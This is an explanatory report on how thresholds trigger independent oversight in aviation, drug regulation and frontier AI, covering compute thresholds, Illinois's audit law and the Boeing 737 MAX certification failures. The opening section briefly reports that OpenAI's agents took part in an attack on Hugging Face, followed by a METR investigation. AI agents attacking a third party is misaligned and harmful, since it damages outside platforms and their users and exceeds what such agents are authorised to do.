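# Threshold-triggered independent oversight in high-stakes industries and its application to frontier AI

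## What does it mean for a threshold to trigger independent oversight?

Threshold-triggered oversight regulates dangerous work by naming a value or event in advance and requiring an outside check on any company that reaches it. Aviation, medicine, nuclear power, chemicals and banking all have such rules, and governments are starting to adopt them for artificial intelligence. Illinois passed one in 2026. It applies to developers of AI models trained with more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, if the developer and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Each of these developers must hire an independent third party to audit its compliance every year. This duty starts on January 1, 2028, or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later, according to *Illinois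 Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a note by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

A trigger threshold is a value or event, fixed in advance, that brings an oversight duty into force when it is reached or occurs. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a group of experts wrote at the request of the state's governor, describes numerical thresholds as a simple decision rule that gives cases above a set value more scrutiny than cases below it. The advocacy group ARI (2026) claims that the Trump administration regularly prevents the release of advanced AI models on "unspecified criteria". If that is accurate, the administration is exercising oversight, possibly strong oversight, but without a trigger threshold, because developers cannot tell beforehand what will bring it on.

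Independent oversight is checking by people who do not answer to the company and do not gain if it passes. This excludes internal audit, which *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025) describes as a management function that reports directly to the board. Internal auditors may be independent of the managers they examine, but they still work for the company. Other cases are harder to classify. After OpenAI's agents took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, the non-profit METR investigated. The inquiry used about $400,000 in computing credits, which OpenAI provided free, according to The Next Web's *California is deciding who may verify AI* (2026). OpenAI could have withheld those credits, even though they were not a reward for a lenient verdict.

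Five questions are enough to describe any regime of this kind. With the answers for Illinois, so far as they go:

1. What does the rule measure? Training computation and revenue.
2. Who takes the measurement? For computation, usually the developer. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) found that existing rules in the EU and the US rested on figures that developers report themselves, with no independent technical check.
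3. Who comes in? An auditor whom the developer retains, and who must be independent and suitably experienced, as the law firm DLA Piper (2026) explains.
4. What may the outsider do? The possibilities run from advising, through publishing findings, to vetoing the product. The Illinois auditor gets access to all necessary materials and produces a report.
5. At what moment in the product's life? Once a year, whatever the developer happens to be training or releasing at the time.

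It matters who measures whether a company has crossed a threshold. *The California Report* cites an earlier AI rule in New York as a warning that when companies alone decide whether a rule covers them, they may conclude that it does not, and the rule then achieves little.

### Kinds of trigger

A trigger can be based on risk, stated as the likelihood and severity of harm. US aviation's limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours is the standard example, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) uses it as a model. A capability trigger is based on what an AI system can do, such as significantly helping someone make a biological weapon. A quantity trigger is based on a physical or computational measure. *The California Report* gives the example of the US Clean Air Act, which requires permits for facilities whose emissions of a regulated pollutant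 reach 100 or 250 tons a year, depending on the type of facility. Training computation is the equivalent measure for AI.

Company size is another possible trigger, though a disputed one. US law singles out banks with $250 billion or more in assets for heightened scrutiny. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose that AI statutes similarly cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. *The California Report* is wary of generic measures of size. It notes that some leading AI companies have few employees, and that the Chinese company DeepSeek showed a small organisation can build a highly influential model. A headcount or revenue test would also cover big firms from other industries that are only trying AI out. Illinois partly meets the objection by covering only companies that are large and have trained a large model. This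 excludes a retailer experimenting with AI, but it also excludes a small company with a powerful model, which is more worrying.

Finally, an event can trigger oversight. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes reviews after major training runs, new releases and serious incidents. Triggers based on accidents don't require anyone to list every possible harm beforehand, but they prompt a review only after harm has occurred.

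### The AI terms

An AI model is a very large, structured set of numbers called parameters. In a training run, computers adjust the parameters so that the model learns from data. Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations this takes, usually counted in floating-point operations, or FLOP. One Nvidia A100 processor running at its rated speed performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ operations in a week (Heim and Koessler, 2024, *Training Compute Thresholds*). At that rate, 10,000 such processors would take about a year to reach the Illinois figure.

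A training compute threshold must specify which stages of training count. After the main run, called pre-training, developers adjust the model further with methods such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because the later rounds were usually small and developers repeat them many times. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the US Congress whose text Rep. Trahan's office (2026) published in July, counts every stage.

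Frontier AI means general-purpose models that match or exceed the most capable ones in existence, though the term has no agreed definition. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) lists competing definitions based on relative capability, on capability combined with risk, and on training compute, and notes that some people regard the term as hype. Brundage and colleagues include any general-purpose system no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. Under a definition like that, an unchanged model can stop qualifying as the best systems improve.

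A capability evaluation tests what a model can do, for example whether it can carry out parts of a cyberattack. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks call for which safeguards. Internal deployment is the use of a model inside the company that built it, often before any public release. If the check comes at release, staff may already have been running the model for some time. Brundage and colleagues point out that a model can cause harm without ever reaching an outside customer. *The California Report* draws a comparison with biosecurity, where rules govern laboratory research whether or not anything reaches the public.

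### Why rules measure something other than risk

Risk is the reason for all these rules, yet many of them measure something else. *The California Report* names three practical considerations: when a quantity becomes known, how hard it is to measure, and whether outsiders can verify it. Training compute does well on all of them, at least in principle. Developers estimate it before a run starts, because they have to budget for it, so a rule can impose duties on the training itself. Capabilities become measurable only once there is a model to test, and the number of users only after release. Compute is also a matter of fairly simple arithmetic, and the companies that rent out processors could confirm the figure without seeing a model's design. (That they could does not mean that they do, as the reliance on self-reported figures shows.)

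Heim and Koessler add that training runs using more compute cost more. On their 2024 assumptions, the processing for a run of 10²⁵ operations cost about $7 million and for one of 10²⁶ about $70 million, so a high threshold exempts small developers. A compute threshold is also harder to game than one based on test scores because, with a given training method, a developer who cuts compute to stay under it generally gets a weaker model.

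A compute threshold measures risk only indirectly. More compute tends to reduce a model's prediction error, lower error tends to bring greater capability, and greater capability tends to bring greater risk, but each link is loose, so the link between compute and risk is looser still. Heim and Koessler propose matching the burden to the quality of the measure. A crude proxy can justify light, provisional duties, such as notifying a regulator or running tests, but heavier and lasting duties should wait for a better measure. This seems right, and it means that a threshold has to be judged together with the duties it triggers.

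### Compute as filter, capability as trigger, risk as justification

Koessler and colleagues apply the same idea by giving each type of threshold a different role. Compute thresholds are an initial filter for identifying models that deserve scrutiny and some precautionary security. Capability thresholds are the key trigger for additional safety measures, up to and including a pause. Risk thresholds would in theory be the best basis for decisions about these measures, but estimates of AI risk are still too unreliable for that. For now, risk thresholds are mainly useful for justifying where the capability thresholds are set.

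The first step is to state how much risk is too much, for instance a given increase in the probability that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon. The next is to build a risk model, which maps the pathways from a risk factor to actual harm. In the weapon example, these depend on whether an AI model can give the instructions, whether someone has the will and the access to use them, and how well society can respond. The analyst then sets the capability threshold at the level where the estimated risk would exceed the stated limit. Koessler and colleagues thought that developers in 2024 were mostly asking whether a capability *could* cause large-scale harm and neglecting how likely it was to do so, which can make thresholds too strict. Without a common measure of risk, a company may also unknowingly tolerate far more danger from one capability than from another.

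Stating the acceptable risk beforehand makes it harder for a company to decide, after seeing a result, that it is acceptable. But the company may be tempted to understate its estimate of the risk instead. Koessler and colleagues accept this objection, which is one reason they want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them. They also regard regulators as the most legitimate bodies to set the thresholds.

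*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) argues that compute should be the primary trigger rather than just a filter, with evaluations helping to adjust the threshold's level. It shares the premise that nobody can quantify AI risk as engineers quantify the risk of flying, but favors compute because evaluations test only for dangers that someone has thought of. That is a serious point, but the paper proposes that the threshold trigger a pause in development, which is about the heaviest consequence available. On Heim and Koessler's reasoning, a crude proxy is least suitable for triggering consequences that heavy.

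In this scheme, crossing a capability threshold triggers safety measures, which need not involve an outsider. For example, *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) describes the capability thresholds in Anthropic's, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's safety frameworks as triggers for stronger security and deployment controls. Independent oversight requires a further rule specifying which outsiders must be involved. Koessler and colleagues mention some candidates, including outside evaluators and a regulator that can veto the decision or whose permission the company needs.

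### Evaluators, auditors and regulators

An evaluator tests an AI system or assesses its risk. An auditor checks whether a company follows a stated rule or its own policy, for example whether it ran the tests it promised in its safety framework. A regulator is a public authority that sets or approves the rules and can enforce them. Usage varies, and Brundage and colleagues use "audit" for both checking a company's claims and evaluating its systems against outside standards.

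The FRONTIER Act would spread these roles across several bodies. A government official would license private verification organisations, and each very large developer would have to retain one, according to a summary from Rep. Trahan's office (2026). The verifier would assess whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards reduce catastrophic risk to an acceptable level. The Illinois auditor has the narrower task of checking compliance with the law's requirements for frameworks. A developer that wrote a weak but valid framework and followed it could therefore pass in Illinois and fail under the federal bill.

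In older industries, independent oversight does not depend on the company's consent. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compared nuclear power, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation, and found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk, with repeated inspections by public or third-party bodies. AI, by contrast, relied mainly on self-governance and voluntary commitments. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, supports third-party assessment "where appropriate", which lets developers decide when an assessment is needed.

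### The two errors

Danger is a matter of degree, but a threshold only separates cases that trigger oversight from those that don't, so every threshold will catch some harmless cases and miss some dangerous ones. Suppose that developers train 100 models in a year and that 10 of them are dangerous, though nobody knows which. The figures below are invented.

| Rule for requiring a full audit | Models audited | Dangerous models caught | Harmless models audited | Dangerous models missed |
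|---|---|---|---|---|
| High compute threshold | 8 | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Low compute threshold | 30 | 9 | 21 | 1 |
| Low compute threshold, then a capability evaluation | 10 | 8 | 2 | 2 |

Lowering the threshold catches four more dangerous models but requires 22 more audits, 18 of them on harmless models. If an audit costs $1 million, each additional dangerous model costs $5.5 million to find. That is worth paying if a missed model could cause a catastrophe that the audit would prevent, but not if the audit is a formality. Adding an evaluation between the filter and the audit removes most of the needless audits, but it lets one more dangerous model through and requires 30 evaluations, which also cost money.

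People will disagree about whether it is worse for a threshold to cover too much or too little, partly because different people bear the consequences. Brundage and colleagues warn that small startups might give up on a product because they cannot manage even a light audit, while the public bears the risk from a dangerous model that nobody examined. They suggest letting technically knowledgeable regulators grant quick exemptions. The EU's AI Act allows both errors to be corrected. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" once its training compute exceeds 10²⁵ operations, but the developer may show that its model does not, and the European Commission may designate a model below the threshold.

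## How does aviation decide what must be checked, and by whom?

In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) must approve every new airliner design before the airplane carries passengers. Thresholds affect only how deep the scrutiny goes. Engineers work out what would happen if each system on the airplane failed. The worse the consequence, the rarer the failure must be and the more evidence the manufacturer must produce. Employees of the manufacturer do much of the checking on the FAA's behalf.

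### From application to airworthiness

For a large airplane the process can take about five years. It runs roughly as follows.

1. The manufacturer applies for a type certificate, which approves a design rather than an individual airplane.
2. The FAA and the manufacturer settle the certification basis, meaning the list of rules that the design must meet. These are normally the rules in force on the date of application. The FAA adds special conditions for novel features that the existing rules don't cover, and it sometimes grants exemptions.
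3. The manufacturer carries out a hazard assessment. It lists the airplane's functions, supposes that each one fails or misbehaves, and classifies the consequences by severity.
4. The manufacturer shows compliance through analysis, simulator sessions, ground tests and flight tests. FAA pilots fly the airplane too.
5. The FAA issues the type certificate.
6. The factory needs a production certificate, for which the FAA examines whether its quality system can turn out airplanes that match the approved design.
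7. Each finished airplane needs its own airworthiness certificate, confirming that it matches the design and is in a condition to fly safely.

A manufacturer that wants to sell abroad also needs foreign authorities to validate its certificate. If American and European rules differ, the manufacturer has to satisfy both or obtain an exemption or equivalent, according to the FAA's *System Safety Assessments* (2024), the notice that set out the current main safety rule.

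### Severity classes

That rule is section 25.1309 of the federal aviation regulations. It applies to "failure conditions", which are the effects of one or more failures on the airplane and the people in it. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular explaining one acceptable way to comply, gives the effects and probabilities in the table below. The last three columns come from DO-178C, the industry standard for airborne software.

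| Failure condition | Typical effect | Highest probability allowed per flight hour | Software level | Objectives | Objectives requiring independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No safety effect | Inconvenience | No limit | E | 0 | 0 |
| Minor | Slightly more work for the crew, some discomfort | About 1 in 1,000 | D | 26 | 2 |
| Major | Much more work for the crew, possible injuries | About 1 in 100,000 | C | 62 | 5 |
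| Hazardous | Crew too overloaded to rely on, or a few serious or fatal injuries | About 1 in 10 million | B | 69 | 18 |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with loss of the airplane | About 1 in a billion | A | 71 | 30 |

Severity also determines how much the manufacturer must prove. For a major failure condition, the FAA may accept engineering judgment and a comparison with similar systems already in service. For a hazardous or catastrophic one, it expects a very thorough assessment and early agreement on the method. The boundary between major and hazardous is therefore in effect a trigger threshold, and the manufacturer is the first to judge which side of it a failure falls on.

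### Where one in a billion comes from

The figure goes back to Concorde. In the 1960s the British aviation authority took the probability of a severe accident to be about one per million flight hours. It roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from hazards in the design of the aircraft's systems, which left those systems a total allowance of one per ten million hours. The Concorde standard set no number for any single catastrophic failure condition. But adding up every hazard to check the total proved onerous, so the British assumed that an airplane had no more than 100 catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

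10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

The FAA adopted the approach in 1982, and the numbers have not changed since.

None of the three inputs describes the airplane under review. If a modern design had 300 catastrophic failure conditions, each exactly at its limit, the total would be three times the allowance. The limit also looks less strict over the life of a large fleet. If 5,000 airplanes each fly 3,000 hours a year for 25 years, they fly 375 million hours in total. Over that time, one failure condition at the limit would cause about 0.4 crashes, and a hundred would cause about 37. The system works only if most conditions are much rarer than the limit. The FAA argues for keeping the numbers because airplanes designed this way have proved acceptably safe in service. It doesn't present them as targets for the accident rate.

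Nobody can confirm a failure probability of one in a billion per hour by flying the airplane, because a billion hours is about 114,000 years. Engineers instead calculate it from the failure rates of components. If two sensors each fail once in 100,000 hours, the probability that both fail in the same hour is one in ten billion, provided that the failures are independent. But ice, a maintenance mistake or a shared design error could disable both at once. Manufacturers therefore have to look for common causes, and the rule forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however low its calculated probability. Even a calculated probability below one in a billion doesn't satisfy the FAA if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

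The 2024 revision also addressed failures that go unnoticed until a second failure occurs. In the FAA's example, a hidden fault has a 4 in 1,000 chance of being present, and a further failure has a probability of 2.5 in 10 million. The combined probability is one in a billion, which used to be acceptable. The design now fails because the new rule caps the probability of the hidden fault at 1 in 1,000. Regulators were slow to make this change. An expert working group recommended consistent criteria in 2010, Europe adopted them in January 2020, and the American rule took effect in September 2024.

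### Software and independence

Failure rates have little use for software because it doesn't wear out. A programming error produces the same wrong result whenever the same circumstances arise, and a complex system has too many possible states to test them all. The FAA therefore accepts evidence that the manufacturer developed the software carefully, and it expects more care when a malfunction would be more severe. The DO-178C standard sets objectives for this work, such as showing that every requirement has been implemented and that the tests exercise the code thoroughly.

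Between level C and level A, the number of objectives rises only from 62 to 71, but the number requiring an independent check rises from 5 to 30. The main additional requirement for the most dangerous software is therefore that someone else check the same kinds of work.

Independence in DO-178C means that the person verifying a piece of work did not produce it, and in some cases an automated tool can do the verification. This helps catch errors the author would miss, but it is not independent oversight, because the verifier can be a colleague who works for the same manager. Any check from outside the company has to come from the FAA's own review of the records.

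### Delegation to the manufacturer

FAA staff often don't do the checking themselves. US law allows the agency to delegate examination, testing and inspection to qualified private persons. Under a program called Organization Designation Authorization, a company can hold this authority, and selected employees decide on the FAA's behalf whether their employer's work complies. Most aviation authorities delegate in some form, mainly because the manufacturers have the expertise, according to the Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The FAA commissioned this review from specialists at NASA and ten aviation authorities, including the FAA itself.

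An engineer in this position is paid by the company whose work he or she approves. Any independence in the arrangement comes from the regulator, which must decide which approvals to keep and supervise the ones it delegates. For Boeing, a single FAA office did both. The Joint Authorities Technical Review thought that even extensive delegation need not compromise safety if the FAA stayed adequately involved, but the FAA's involvement in the 737 MAX was inadequate.

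### The Boeing 737 MAX

In December 2010 Airbus announced the A320neo, a version of its A320 with new engines that burned less fuel. Boeing had been considering replacing the 737 with an entirely new airplane, which would have taken years longer to develop. In July 2011 American Airlines, a major Boeing customer, ordered 260 Airbus jets. Within weeks Boeing committed to putting new engines on the 737 instead.

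A derivative design also had regulatory advantages. The FAA first certified the 737 in 1967, and the MAX was its 12th derivative. Under the FAA's Changed Product Rule, a manufacturer need only reassess the parts of a design that it changes and the areas those changes affect, and some parts may meet older versions of the rules. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed this process properly. It concluded that the process handled separate changes well but did not adequately address their cumulative effect or how the changed airplane would behave as a whole.

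Airlines also wanted the MAX to fly like the previous 737, because their pilots could then switch to it without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per airplane if its pilots needed such training.

The new engines were larger and sat in a different position, which changed how the airplane handled. To keep its handling consistent with earlier 737s, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), as the FAA's *737 Technical Advisory Board Final Report* (2022) explains. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabilizer, a movable surface at the tail, to push the nose down.

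Boeing first designed MCAS for a rare high-speed turn and limited each movement of the stabilizer to 0.6 degrees. It later extended the system to low-speed flight and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that the hazard assessments were not consistently updated, and that nobody had identified how the changes might affect the crew's workload.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, later found that Boeing had classified an unwanted activation of MCAS in normal flight as major, on the assumption that pilots would quickly recognise and counteract it. As the table above shows, a major failure condition may occur about once in 100,000 hours, and a single failure is allowed to cause it. Boeing could therefore let MCAS rely on one of the airplane's two angle-of-attack sensors. If Boeing had classified the condition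 as catastrophic, FAA guidance would have ruled out that design.

The FAA was poorly placed to challenge this classification. It had delegated a high percentage of the approvals to Boeing, its office was understaffed, and some of its engineers had limited experience with the technology. Boeing's submissions never presented MCAS as one complete function, so a reviewer would have had to piece it together from scattered documents. During certification, the description of MCAS was removed from the draft crew operating manual, and the FAA board that assesses pilot training was not fully aware of what the system did. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that the FAA could not independently assess Boeing's certification work on MCAS. It also reported signs of undue pressure on the Boeing employees acting for the FAA.

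On October 29, 2018, Lion Air flight 610 crashed into the sea 13 minutes after leaving Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. A mechanic had fitted a refurbished angle-of-attack sensor the day before, and its false readings made MCAS force the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it. On March 10, 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after takeoff from Addis Ababa, again after false readings from one sensor, killing all 157 people aboard. This account comes from the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which its Democratic majority staff wrote after an 18-month investigation.

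Some people blamed the airlines, whose failings probably made the crashes more likely, but the safety assessment had assumed that pilots would react faster than even a Boeing test pilot did. Lion Air had a poor safety record, and the European Union had banned it between 2007 and 2016. The faulty sensor had already set off MCAS on the Lion Air airplane's previous flight, when an off-duty pilot in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew which switches to use. The captain did not record their use in the maintenance log. The first officer of the Ethiopian flight had only 207 hours on 737s, but each of the other three pilots on the two fatal flights had more than 4,000. The committee also describes a simulator test in which the Boeing test pilot took about ten seconds to respond to MCAS, with a "catastrophic" result.

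The committee put production pressures first among its five main factors, according to JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020). Its Republican members called the report "partisan", according to Airline Weekly's *737 MAX Accidents 'Horrific Culmination' of Boeing, FAA Missteps, House Says*. Competition with Airbus explains Boeing's hurry and its wish to avoid new training, but it doesn't explain the crashes by itself, because Airbus was in the same race, also put new engines on an old design, and had no comparable disaster. Independent oversight is supposed to work even when a company is in a hurry, but Boeing's own employees did much of the oversight of the 737 MAX.

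Boeing and the FAA both suggested that the MAX had complied with the regulations. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure thought this made matters worse, because a system that could approve such an airplane was "fundamentally flawed". The Joint Authorities Technical Review was more reserved. It found the documentation so fragmented that it was hard to tell whether Boeing had fully demonstrated compliance, and noted that compliance doesn't guarantee safety when systems interact in ways that no rule foresaw. It also credited the FAA's process with a major part in an exemplary safety record, including only one US airline passenger death in more than ten years. The process had worked well for decades on airplanes whose systems were easier to consider one at a time.

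### What Congress changed

The Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which became law in December 2020, kept delegation but made it harder for a company to control the people acting for the FAA. The agency now approves those a manufacturer selects for this work, and managers who interfere with them face penalties. Manufacturers must disclose safety-critical information, including details of systems that can move the controls without a pilot's command. The FAA may not delegate certain decisions about critical design features until it has reviewed the assumptions about how people will behave, which the MCAS assessment got wrong. The FAA also revised its advisory circular, as the act instructed, so that applicants clearly document failure modes and pilot response times.

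One provision of the act soon caused commercial problems for Boeing. It required airliners newly certified from the end of 2022 to have a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 lacks. Two further versions of the MAX were still awaiting certification then. Congress exempted them on the condition that Boeing add other safety improvements across the MAX fleet.

The act also set up an expert panel to examine how manufacturers manage delegated work. In February 2024 the panel reported that Boeing's reorganisation of its unit for this work had reduced, but not eliminated, opportunities for retaliation against employees acting for the FAA. The month before, the cover over an unused door opening had blown off another MAX during an Alaska Airlines flight. The NTSB found that the factory had left out the four bolts that should have held it in place. The approved design included the bolts, so this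 was a production failure that better type certification would not have caught. The FAA responded by capping 737 production and sending more of its own inspectors to the factory.

The FAA has since expanded delegation again, but cautiously. It had taken back the final airworthiness certification of individual MAX airplanes in 2019 and of Boeing 787s in 2022. In 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authorization for three years. From September 29, it also let the company issue some of the airworthiness certificates for both models, with FAA inspectors and Boeing staff taking alternate weeks. Alternating is a sensible safeguard because the FAA can compare its inspectors' findings with Boeing's on the same production lines.

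### When an accident brings in the investigator

Airlines run voluntary programs for reporting lesser problems, but an accident automatically triggers an outside investigation. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a United Nations agency, maintains the rules in Annex 13 to the international convention on civil aviation. Accidents include deaths or serious injuries connected with operating the aircraft, major structural damage, and the disappearance of the aircraft. The country where the accident happens must start an investigation, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built are entitled to take part. For larger aircraft, the duty extends to serious incidents, in which an accident nearly happened. The only permitted purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame.

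Annex 13 also requires the investigating authority to be independent of the aviation regulator, because the regulator's own decisions may be among the causes. For the same reason, Congress removed the NTSB from the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA, in 1974. An investigator that is independent of the regulator can still have other conflicts of interest. Ethiopia's investigation bureau was part of the transport ministry, and the Ethiopian government owned the airline. The NTSB complained that the bureau's final report paid too little attention to the crew's performance. The NTSB also had a potential conflict, as an agency of the country where Boeing builds its airplanes.

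While a crash is being investigated, the regulator decides whether the airplane keeps flying. Nine days after the Lion Air crash, the FAA ordered a revision of the flight manual to explain how to deal with a stabilizer that moved on its own. In December 2018 it estimated that, without a fix to MCAS, the MAX fleet could suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. It let the airplane fly while Boeing worked on the software, and prohibited flights in the United States only on March 13, 2019, three days after the second crash. The FAA's (2021) summary of its review of the redesigned airplane lists the reliance on a single sensor and the repeated MCAS commands as the first two safety issues.

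The NTSB can recommend changes but cannot order them. The FAA must reply within 90 days, but it can disagree or delay acting. In 1999, after investigating the crash of an earlier 737 near Pittsburgh, the NTSB recommended changes to the rules on rudders and jammed flight controls. The FAA lists these among the recommendations that its 2024 rule addresses. The list also includes a 2014 recommendation that the FAA give its engineers written guidance and training, so that manufacturers' safety assessments of new technology would identify and justify all their assumptions. The FAA published that guidance in 2024, seven years after it certified the 737 MAX.

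## How does drug and device regulation trigger outside review, and at what cost?

In the United States, a new drug faces outside review before the first person takes it, usually years before the company developing it has anything to sell. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) examines the plan for the first human trial, and an ethics board must approve the plan. Further checks follow as more people take the drug, and the company can't sell it until the FDA explicitly approves it.

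Requiring review before human trials protects volunteers whom a rule triggered by sales would miss. About 90% of the drugs that enter human trials never win approval (Cohen, Gurun and Li, *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems*, 2020). If review began only when a company wanted to sell a drug, nobody outside the company would examine most of the drugs that volunteers take.

### The disasters behind the gates

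In 1937 the Massengill company sold sulfanilamide, an antibacterial drug, as a liquid dissolved in diethylene glycol, which is poisonous. The company had checked the liquid's flavor and appearance but not its toxicity, and no law required a safety test. The product, Elixir Sulfanilamide, killed more than 100 people, many of them children. The FDA could seize it only because "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, which it didn't. In 1938 Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling it if the FDA raised no objection within a set period, normally 60 days.

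A German company began selling thalidomide as a sedative in 1957, and doctors in dozens of countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in an estimated 10,000 or more children. In the United States, an FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly judged the application incomplete, which restarted the 60-day review period each time, and thalidomide never went on sale there. But the law barely regulated trials, so the American applicant was meanwhile able to give the drug to more than 1,000 doctors for "investigational" use. About 20,000 Americans took it, and at least 17 children were born with the defects.

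In 1962 Congress gave the FDA control over human trials and required researchers to obtain patients' consent. It also required companies to prove that a drug is effective as well as safe, and to get the FDA's explicit approval before selling it.

### From the first dose to the pharmacy

After laboratory and animal tests, the company files an investigational new drug application (IND) containing the test results, the manufacturing details and the trial plan. Nobody may give the drug to a human subject until the IND takes effect, which happens 30 days after the FDA receives it unless the agency permits an earlier start or imposes a "clinical hold", according to the regulation in FindLaw's *General requirements for use of an investigational new drug*.

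The FDA can impose a hold on a clinical trial if volunteers would face an unreasonable risk, or if the application contains too little information to judge the risk. Some commenters wanted the FDA to delay holds made on other grounds until the company had exhausted its appeals. The FDA replied in *New Drug, Antibiotic and Biologic Drug Product Regulations* that it had designed the procedure for reviewers who have little time to decide.

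The trial also needs approval from an institutional review board, as Advarra's *How the IND 30-day Hold Impacts Clinical Trial Activities* explains. This ethics board has at least five members, including one non-scientist and one person with no other tie to the institution. It weighs the risks to volunteers against the likely benefits and checks what the researchers will tell the volunteers. These boards are only partly independent, because many belong to the hospital or university where the trial takes place, and others are businesses, such as Advarra, that charge for their reviews.

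Human testing then usually proceeds in three phases. Phase 1 tests how the body handles the drug and which doses are tolerable in about 20 to 80 people, often healthy volunteers. Phase 2 looks for signs of benefit in up to a few hundred patients. Phase 3 compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. The company doesn't need a new IND for each phase, but it must send the FDA each new trial plan, and the FDA can impose a hold at any time.

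These precautions sometimes fail. In London in 2006, six healthy volunteers suffered multiple organ failure after taking the first human doses of an antibody called TGN1412. The British regulator and an ethics committee had approved the trial. The researchers had dosed the volunteers minutes apart, so they couldn't see how one reacted before dosing the next. Regulators now expect researchers to wait between the first volunteers in this kind of trial.

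In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug, so they can't see whether one group is doing worse. A data monitoring committee of doctors and statisticians from outside the company checks for this by examining the accumulating results in private, then recommends whether to continue the trial. US rules require a committee only for certain emergency research in which patients cannot consent, but companies commonly appoint one for a large trial that measures deaths.

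The committee needs a stopping rule because each look at the data is another chance to be misled by luck. If it looks five times and stops at the first result that would arise by chance only 5% of the time, it has about a 14% chance of wrongly stopping the trial of a drug with no effect. The O'Brien-Fleming rule, a common remedy, requires very strong evidence early on and less as the trial proceeds. With five looks, the threshold for stopping is a result with about a 1 in 200,000 probability of arising by chance at the first look, and about 1 in 24 at the last. Committees often accept weaker evidence when the drug appears to be doing harm.

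In December 2006, the committee overseeing Pfizer's trial of torcetrapib, a cholesterol drug, found that 82 patients taking it had died, versus 51 in the comparison group, and recommended stopping the trial. Pfizer, which had spent about $800 million on the drug, abandoned it at once.

If the trials succeed, the company applies for marketing approval. The application can exceed 100,000 pages, and Cohen and colleagues cite an estimate that the FDA approves about 60% of those it receives. Reviewers typically analyze the material from scratch so that the company's presentation does not sway them, as the Harvard physician Aaron Kesselheim says in The Scientist's *New FDA Policies for Faster Drug Reviews Met with Mixed Reactions*. This differs from the arrangement in aviation, where the manufacturer's own employees make many of the regulator's findings. (Anyone proposing an "FDA for AI" has to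 decide which of these gates to copy.)

### What 3,000 patients cannot show

Even a large trial will miss rare harms. If each patient independently has a probability *p* of serious harm, the probability that none of *n* patients suffers it is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with seeing no harm at all:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*

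Under what statisticians call the rule of three, if 3,000 patients take a drug and none suffers serious harm, the true rate could still be about 1 in 1,000. Among two million users, that would mean 2,000 people harmed. Ruling out a rate of 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients without a case. International guidelines regard about 1,500 people as usually enough for a drug meant for long-term use, but even if none of them were harmed, the true rate could still be 1 in 500. The calculation also assumes that future patients will resemble those in the trial, but they are often older, sicker and taking other medicines.

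Approval therefore can't be the last check. Companies must report certain harms to the regulator, and each report can trigger further review.

| Product and stage | Event | Company's deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Drug in a US trial | Unexpected fatal or life-threatening reaction, probably due to the drug | 7 days |
| Drug in a US trial | Other serious, unexpected reaction, probably due to the drug | 15 days |
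| Drug on sale in the US | Serious, unexpected harm, whether or not the drug caused it | 15 days |
| Device on sale in the US | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | 30 days |
| Device on sale in the US | Event calling for action to prevent substantial harm to the public | 5 working days |
| Device on sale in the EU | Serious incident | 15 days, or less for deaths and public threats |

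A harm is "unexpected" if the product's safety information doesn't list it, or if it is worse than the listing suggests. The FDA can respond to reports by halting a trial, changing a drug's label or moving to withdraw the drug. A 2007 law also let the agency order new studies and impose special controls on risky drugs, such as enrolling every patient in a central registry, as Psychiatric Times describes.

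It is unclear how much the 2007 law helped. According to AJMC's *Postmarket Drug Safety Timelines Largely Unchanged After FDA Amendments Act*, a review of 560 drugs found no overall change in the time between approval and the first safety action, although some kinds of action came earlier. Time to first action is an imperfect measure of the law's effect because better trials before approval would leave fewer problems to find quickly afterward.

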